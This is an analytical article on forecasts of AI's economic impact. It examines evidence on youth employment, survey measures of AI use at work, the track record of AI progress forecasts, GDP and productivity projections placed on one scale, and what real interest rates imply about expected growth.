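The most striking evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work after generative AI became widely used. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect.

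A relative decline doesn't measure how many jobs disappeared. If employment falls from 100 to 94 in exposed occupations and rises from 100 to 108 in the others, the relative decline is 13 percent (1 − 94/108), though the exposed group shrank by only 6 percent. Comparing occupations this way removes the effect of anything that hits them all equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring, but not the effect of other things that hit exposed occupations harder. Higher interest rates after 2022, for example, may have hurt software companies more than hospitals.

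Humlum and Vestergaard looked for the same pattern in their Danish data, which also show which firms had adopted generative AI. They found similar declines among young workers, but the declines were not strongly linked to adoption. This is a serious problem for the simplest explanation, that firms are replacing beginners with AI, because the firms that use AI should then have cut back the most. AI could still have contributed to the declines. A firm might stop hiring beginners because it expects to use AI later, or because it has lost customers to competitors that already use it.

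Martha Gimbel and colleagues examined the whole labor market and found that the mix of workers across occupations more and less exposed to AI had been broadly stable. Their method would detect a large movement of workers out of exposed occupations, but it could miss the fall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If, for example, young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 1 percent of all workers, a 13 percent fall in their number would reduce total employment by only 0.13 percent. If firms hired older people for the same jobs, the mix of occupations would not change.

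Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Lower demand for workers would normally reduce both. Steady wages may mean that AI makes the remaining workers more valuable, but they can also result from a change in who has a job. If a firm employs eight people at $100,000 and two beginners at $50,000, the average salary is $90,000. If one beginner leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $94,400 without anyone getting a raise.

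The more recent review by Carollo and colleagues leaves the disagreement unresolved. They find some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effects on the labor market as small and somewhat mixed. They expect most of the transition is still to come.

The construction boom also makes job losses from AI harder to detect in the unemployment rate. If Furman is right that the boom and the stock market have lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points, or about half a million people in a labor force of some 170 million, AI could have put a similar number out of work without a visible rise in the rate.

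The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect young workers to fare only somewhat worse than others if AI improves quickly. Their median forecast for unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds in 2030 is 9.0 percent under slow progress and 11.0 percent under rapid progress, a difference of 2 points, compared with 1 point for all workers.

### How much people use AI at work

Survey estimates of AI use by people and firms vary, largely because the surveys measure different things. A Federal Reserve note compiled three estimates from late 2025, according to TechInformed. The Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms used AI, a survey of workers found that 41 percent used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labor force worked at a firm that had adopted AI.

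All three could be right. Suppose nine small firms have 5 workers each and a tenth firm has 155. If only the large firm adopts AI, 10 percent of firms use it, but 78 percent of workers work at a firm that does. Only some of those workers will use it themselves.

AI adoption has continued to rise. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported in December that the Census Bureau's figure for AI use had reached about a quarter of businesses, and more than 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent used it daily.

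The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes generative AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But for less than 3 percent of individual tasks, half or more of the people who do the task use AI for it.

For a growth forecast, the share of working time in which people use AI is more informative than the number of users. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate this share in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* by asking workers how many days they used AI in the past week and for how long each day. The answers come in broad ranges, such as 1 to 4 hours a day, so someone who picks that range for all five workdays could have used AI for between 5 and 20 hours. The estimate for late 2024 therefore ranged from 1.3 to 5.4 percent of all work hours. Karger and colleagues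 gave their respondents the midpoint, 3.35 percent.

The economists' median forecasts for the share of work hours assisted by AI are below, in percent.

| Year | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| 2050 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 44.7 | 62.0 |

The forecast for 2030 already looks low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a figure of 5.7 percent for the end of 2025. Todd describes it as a share of work tasks, but it probably comes from the same survey. If so, the share rose by more than 2 points in about a year, and growing half as fast from then on would bring it to 10.1 percent by the start of 2030. At an unchanged pace it would reach about 14 percent, above the economists' forecast for moderate progress. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog describes a steady rise in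 assisted hours and in the time workers save.

AI could assist more hours of work without speeding up economic growth. The economists forecast that AI will assist 40 percent of work hours by 2050, but that GDP will grow just 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. They evidently expect each assisted hour to yield only a modest gain, or most of the gain to have come earlier.

### Why small effects fit both large and small forecasts

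New technologies have usually taken decades to spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Another expected AI to spread faster because its users need little new equipment of their own. The number of people using AI supports the second economist's view. Poleg reports that by the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week. But far fewer firms have reorganized their work around it.

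When a technology is new, a small effect on productivity can mean either that its eventual effect will be small or that it has not spread far yet. Suppose one technology will eventually raise productivity by 2 percent and another by 20 percent. If the first has completed half of its spread and the second only a twentieth, both have raised productivity by 1 percent, and nobody could tell them apart from productivity data alone.

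Output lost during reorganization can hide even more of the eventual gain, which is why some economists in the survey expected productivity to follow a J-shaped path. If ten of 100 equal firms are reorganizing and produce 10 percent less than usual, while ten others have finished and produce 10 percent more, average productivity is the same as if AI had no effect. Once all 100 firms have finished, it will be 10 percent higher. A more valuable technology may have a worse effect on measured productivity at first, because more firms think it is worth reorganizing for.

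Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom that economists associate with computers began in the mid-1990s. Large gains can therefore take a long time to appear, but the effects of many technologies started small and stayed small. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a high forecast should also be able to say when the gains will appear and which firms will have them first.

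Data on AI use may distinguish between the forecasts sooner than productivity data will. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI does 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. By the start of 2030, that share rises to 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. If the share grew at a constant rate in each scenario, it would be about 1.9, 2.6 and 3.4 percent, respectively, by mid-2027. The extreme scenario's share would then be almost twice the modest scenario's, long before the two differ much in unemployment.

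### How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events the company heads predicted within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

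| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
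| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The survey of more than 1,000 researchers put the mathematics forecast almost three decades too late. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

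These misses are partly related because all of the measures depend on how fast AI improves in general, so a single surprise can make every forecast too low at once. Todd also scored only one period, and results from others are more varied. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, while the one clear miss, on a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Those forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, so the choice of forecasters matters a great deal.

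Older surveys also had mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a survey in which 352 AI researchers had estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years after the survey, their forecasts looked about right overall. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. The next survey therefore can't be corrected by subtracting a constant bias, although the recent errors have mostly been in the same direction.

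In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters already expected an advanced AI system later than experts did. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The system had to answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, learn a difficult video game quickly and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. Forecasting ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

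That tournament included a question about explosive growth. Superforecasters gave about a 3 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. In a follow-up survey they gave a 3.8 percent chance that this would happen by 2070, even though it can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The inconsistency is small, but it suggests that the exact size of such low probabilities isn't very informative.

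### The survey's milestones in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had passed some of the milestones that Karger and colleagues set for 2030. In their slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and in the moderate scenario it can handle almost all jobs of up to five days. In August 2025, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half of the time took people a little over two hours. Todd expects AI to complete six-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. An AI that can do this should also complete at least half of eight-hour tasks, which would meet the slow milestone four years early.

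The moderate milestone, which covers freelance jobs that take five working days (about 40 hours), is further away. The length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time doubled in about eight months in 2026, from three hours in April to six. Reaching 40 hours would take another 2.7 doublings, which would happen in the second half of 2028 if that pace continued. The milestone could take longer because "almost all" jobs is a stricter standard than 80 percent, and freelance jobs come with vaguer instructions than test tasks. It would still probably arrive before the end of 2030.

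In mathematics, AI has gone beyond the moderate scenario's incremental advances by solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But the rapid scenario's examples of research are new materials for storing energy and cures for cancer, which need laboratories and trials as well as ideas. The moderate scenario also requires robotaxis that can go anywhere and robots that can load a dishwasher in any US home, and success in software and mathematics is little evidence that either will exist by 2030.

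The economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent. That looks too high for cognitive work, but the survey question is which scenario fits best overall, and slow progress in robotics could lead a panel to choose the slow one.

### Economic forecasts that can be scored

Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Many of the people who underestimated AI's progress were therefore right about its economic effects over the same period.

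Even if the economists moved the full 38.6 percent probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, their expected growth to 2030 would rise by only about half a percentage point (0.386 × 1.3). To forecast much higher growth, they would need a different view of how very capable AI affects an economy, and the record of AI forecasts contains almost no evidence about that effect.

The best-known failed forecast of a technology's economic effect is Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 the internet's impact on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Smith (2026) recalls it in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. Krugman made the prediction when the productivity boom from information technology was already under way. The example shows that an excellent economist can badly underestimate a new technology, but people remember it because it was so wrong, so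 it is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are.

Ordinary growth forecasts for 2026 also look too low. In February, CBO projected growth of 2.2 percent, while in December the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected 2.9 percent. AI spending can explain only part of the difference, because Furman attributes 0.6 percent of GDP to the data center and stock market booms over more than two years.

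A more useful test will come in early 2027, when the government publishes the figures needed to score the short-range forecasts of GDP and productivity that Karger and colleagues collected. They also asked for forecasts of the largest AI company's yearly revenue at the end of 2026, and included a chart whose last value was $10 billion. By September, according to Todd, Anthropic's yearly revenue was about $65 billion. Comparing the revenue forecasts with those for GDP and productivity could show whether the people who foresaw the rise of AI companies also predicted the economy better.

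## Surveys and models on one scale

The official figures that will test the short-range forecasts arrive in 2027. Until then, readers can only compare the forecasts with one another. Surveys mostly report growth rates, task-based studies report ten-year gains, and Korinek and colleagues report levels, but all of these can be converted into one measure: how much larger GDP will be at the start of 2030 than it would be with little or no AI.

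### Converting the forecasts

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth to average 3.3 percent a year from 2025 through 2029 if AI progress is rapid, and 2.0 percent if it is slow. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Five years of 3.3 percent growth make the economy 1.033⁵ = 1.176 times as large.
2. Five years of 2.0 percent growth make it 1.020⁵ = 1.104 times as large.
3. Dividing 1.176 by 1.104 gives 1.065, so rapid progress leaves GDP about 6.5 percent higher.

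This is a little below the 8.3 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and about a fifth of the 32 percent in their extreme one. Even growth of 5.5 percent a year, the economists' median 90th percentile under rapid progress, would leave GDP only 18 percent higher than growth of 2.0 percent would.

The same steps work for total factor productivity (TFP). The economists expected it to grow by 2.0 percent a year under rapid progress and 1.0 percent under slow progress, so after five years it would be 5.0 percent higher under rapid progress ((1.020/1.010)⁵ ≈ 1.050). Acemoglu's gain of 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's of 6.8 percent cover ten years. If the gains arrive at an even pace, they will be about 0.33 percent and 3.4 percent after five years. The GDP figures for these two estimates also include the usual investment response.

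| Percent above a path with little or no AI, start of 2030 | TFP | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Economists, unconditional | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Economists, moderate progress | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 3.4 | 6 |
| Economists, rapid progress | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4 | 32.4 |

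Under rapid progress, the economists expect a larger TFP gain than in the substantial scenario but a smaller GDP gain. Much of the difference comes from lower employment. The economists' medians for participation and unemployment imply that 4.6 percent fewer people have jobs under rapid progress than under slow progress. If labor receives 60 percent of income, that lowers output by almost 3 percent. Without this loss, their GDP gain would be about 9.5 percent. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, nobody leaves the labor force because of AI.

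A common scale also helps to catch mistakes. Korinek and colleagues compare their substantial scenario to Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year and name the Penn Wharton Budget Model among forecasts of similar size. But the Penn Wharton projection that Cunningham lists is 1.5 percent in total by 2035, about a tenth as much, so it belongs near the modest scenario.

### What makes the comparison rough

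The survey's forecasts start in 2025 and the model's base year is 2024, though the model's three scenarios hardly differ before mid-2026. The MIT Stone Center spreads the model's TFP gains evenly over six years and gets 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. These averages don't show how late the gains come. In the final year of the substantial scenario, TFP grows 1.3 percentage points faster than it would without AI. The table's figures for the first five years, which are half the ten-year estimates, are probably too high because adoption usually starts slowly.

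The survey's slow scenario also includes some AI. If that AI raised GDP by 1.6 percent, as in the modest scenario, the gain economists forecast from rapid progress would go from 6.5 percent relative to the slow scenario to 8.2 percent relative to no AI (1.065 × 1.016 = 1.082), almost exactly the substantial scenario's figure.

Subtracting medians can also mislead, because the median forecasts under slow and rapid progress may come from different economists. For example, three economists might forecast growth of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.9 percent under slow progress, and 2.5, 3.3 and 3.5 percent under rapid progress. The medians are 2.0 and 3.3, as in the survey, and differ by 1.3 points. But each economist's two forecasts differ by 0.5, 1.8 and 0.6 points respectively. The median of those differences is only 0.6 points, which would leave GDP about 3 percent higher instead of 6.5.

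Converting productivity gains into GDP gains adds more uncertainty. GDP rises by 1.75 times as much as TFP in Acemoglu's basic calculation and by 2.7 times as much in the substantial scenario, where automation draws in much more capital. With the higher ratio, Aghion and Bunel's figure for 2030 would be about 9 percent instead of 6. The Bank for International Settlements, also on Cunningham's list, assumed 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for ten years, which compounds to 16 percent. In its model, this raised GDP by almost 30 percent.

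These problems make the order of the middle rows in the table unreliable, but none is large enough to close the gap between the economists' forecasts and the extreme scenario.

### Why the economists land near a middle case

The economists' position on this scale is odd, because AI can do more in the survey's rapid scenario than in the model's extreme scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and there are no new robots. Yet the economists' forecasts are close to the results of a scenario in which AI does 12 percent of the work.

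Slow adoption, the reason the economists gave most often, fits their other answers well. They expected AI to assist 24.2 percent of work hours in 2030 under rapid progress and 8.0 percent under slow progress, a difference of 16.2 percentage points. With a labor share of 60 percent, a TFP gain of 5.0 percent would require AI to make each of those extra hours about 65 percent more productive, compared with the 57 percent assumed in the substantial scenario. The economists' forecasts are consistent with AI that is extremely capable and very useful to those who use it, but which most people don't yet use for most of their work. This check is rough because assisted hours exclude work that AI does without a person.

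The timing of the question also matters, because the growth forecast ends almost a year before the AI in the scenario has to exist. At the start of 2030, GDP in the model's extreme scenario is 32 percent above the path without AI, but a year earlier it is only about 16 percent above. An economist who had that scenario in mind but expected it to arrive a year later should therefore have forecast a gain of about 16 percent. The one-year delay closes about 60 percent of the gap between the extreme scenario and the economists' forecast of 6.5 percent, though 16 percent is still well over twice their forecast.

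The economists may also not have worked through the assumption of rapid progress. An economy with AI that outperforms people at most things is hard to imagine, and adding a percentage point to the usual growth rate is much easier. The best evidence for this is that their growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress is barely higher than their forecast for the late 2020s. By the late 2040s, slow adoption should matter much less, and the question's timing should not matter at all. The forecasts could still be reasonable if AI raises growth only temporarily.

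Slow adoption and the timing of the question are enough to explain the economists' answers for 2030, so there is little need to suppose that they reasoned badly. That possibility is much harder to dismiss for their 2050 answers. Researchers could test it directly by asking the same economists for their growth forecasts and the assumptions behind them, then calculating whether the two are consistent.

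### Asking people for a model's inputs

Korinek and colleagues tried half of that test on the public. In August 2026, they had the polling company Morning Consult ask 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They then used their model to calculate GDP and employment from the answers.

Survey respondents estimated when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Among adults, 24 percent thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40 percent said AI would never make such a discovery.

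The researchers then converted the survey answers into model inputs. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The researchers assumed that all eight tasks would amount to 95 percent of cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of all work, so six tasks correspond to 44 percent of all work (6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62).

| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
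|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 44% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 47% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 55% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Value of a job search outside one's group | 6.4% | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The last input comes from a question about how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer was about eight months, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

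Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on each person's answers. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, with growth of 5.3 percent in the final year, 4.2 percent fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026 and unemployment of 4.6 percent. These figures are close to those in the substantial scenario. But people disagree widely, with the middle half of the GDP results ranging from 3 to 19 percent.

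#### What the method repairs

Respondents no longer have to work out what their beliefs about AI imply for a whole economy, because the model does the compounding and applies the same logic to everyone. Anchoring on the past therefore can't lead two people with the same view of AI to different growth rates. The method also shows where respondents disagree. About 30 percent think AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent think it cuts the time at least in half. Researchers can check beliefs like these against data long before they can check a forecast for 2050.

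Using a model to derive growth from people's views about AI, instead of asking them to forecast it directly, seems to matter. In the earlier survey, by Karger and colleagues, members of the public who forecast growth directly expected 2.4 percent a year through 2029. Compared with 2.0 percent growth, that would make GDP 2 percent higher in 2030, less than a quarter of the increase the model derives from the public's views about AI. The two surveys used different samples, at least six months apart, so faulty reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The model might also be wrong and the direct forecasts right.

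#### What it takes on trust

The result depends heavily on how the researchers translate answers into inputs. They also asked employed people what share of their working hours AI could handle by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, compared with 71 percent from the list of tasks. Using 27 percent would lower the share of all work AI could do to about 17 percent, below even the modest scenario, and would cut the productivity gain by about three fifths. People may underestimate how replaceable their own work is, or they may know their jobs better than they know bookkeeping and contract law.

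The figure for time savings is also fragile. The median falls almost exactly between "a little less time", which the researchers coded as a 25 percent productivity gain, and "about half the time", which they coded as a 100 percent gain. They interpolated to get 55 percent. Without interpolation, a few more answers on either side would have moved the median to one of those two values.

Flaws in the model also affect the method's results. If someone expects AI to save no time but gives the median answer to the other questions, the model's equations still produce a GDP gain of about 5 percent, before counting unemployment. The gain arises because automation shifts tasks to machines, and the model assumes that investors will pay for many more machines. Real firms would have little reason to automate work if doing so saved them nothing.

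Korinek and colleagues did not ask about new tasks, the supply of capital or how quickly wages adjust, and used the substantial scenario's values for all of these. Some of the results' similarity to that scenario, especially for employment, therefore comes from these shared values. The results also come from only 3,259 people. They asked a random part of the sample about 2027 instead of 2030, and could run the model only for people who answered every question, which leaves out those who were unsure.

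### What interest rates imply

Investors also forecast growth, in effect, when they buy long-term bonds. In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the three economists study how to use market prices to forecast the arrival of transformative AI. The main idea is that people who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. To persuade anyone to lend, borrowers then have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Fear of extinction has the same effect, since savings are worthless to someone who expects to be dead. In approximate form:

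real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. With γ = 2, a common choice, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by 2 points. Greater uncertainty lowers the real rate because people save more as a precaution.

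If investors were sure of the economists' rapid scenario, in which growth is 1.3 points higher than under slow progress, real rates would be about 2.6 points higher. If they gave it a 14 percent chance, as the economists do, the effect would be under 0.4 points, which would be hard to distinguish from other movements in rates. The effect of 15 percent growth sustained for years would be obvious. Korinek and colleagues leave this mechanism out of their model and note that including it could raise the return to capital substantially.

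When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates at maturities of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that real yields on 30-year US government bonds were around 3 percent, near an 18-year high. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found in September that most of the year's rise in 10-year yields came from real rates rather than expected inflation.

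Expected growth is only one possible cause of higher interest rates. Robertson's sources mainly blame heavy borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP. Borrowing to build data centers pushes rates up even if the data centers never make the economy grow faster. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that lower housing investment is offsetting this pressure for now.

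Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, attributes high real interest rates to rapid growth ahead. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) casts doubt on this, citing a 2016 study of historical data by James Hamilton and colleagues, who found at most a modest link between growth and real rates. But in newer work, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish find a link across countries when they look at longer-term rates.

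#### How bonds react to news about AI

Event studies better isolate AI's effect on interest rates by measuring how rates change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell after the releases, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if investors expected AI to speed up growth. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

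By the formula, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if good news about AI made investors expect a poorer future, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may shift wealth toward rich people who save much of it, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It may also improve the government's finances, making its debt safer.

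In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If Maresca is right, low interest rates are not evidence against explosive growth.

The pattern may be less robust than it looks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces the fall in yields using an earlier version of the data, but finds that the cumulative effect is much smaller, and hard to distinguish from zero, when the sample includes releases of open models.

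Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, according to *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Even if the whole rise were due to AI, with γ = 2 it would imply only half a percentage point of extra growth a year, about what the economists' unconditional forecast implies. But the paper finds that news about AI doesn't explain the rise, and neither does news about government debt or monetary policy.

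Bond markets therefore give no sign that investors as a group expect double-digit growth. This is weaker evidence than it was in 2023, because economists now have several models in which AI could speed up growth without raising interest rates. A bond price also combines beliefs about AI, government debt and risk, whereas the other methods separate at least some of their assumptions.

| Method | AI capability | Adoption | Economic effect |
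|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | A scenario states it, or respondents judge it | Respondents judge it, usually without giving a figure | Respondents judge it |
| Task-based estimates | A fixed share of exposed tasks | The share of those tasks where AI is profitable | Savings from experiments, weighted by spending |
| Growth models | An assumed path, often to full automation | Often automatic once AI can do a task, or limited by investment | Equations for production, investment and research |
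| Survey answers in a model | Respondents judge it task by task | Respondents give a share | Respondents give the time saved, and the model calculates the rest |
| Market prices | Part of investors' overall expectations | Part of the same expectations | Inferred from interest rates, if the theory holds |
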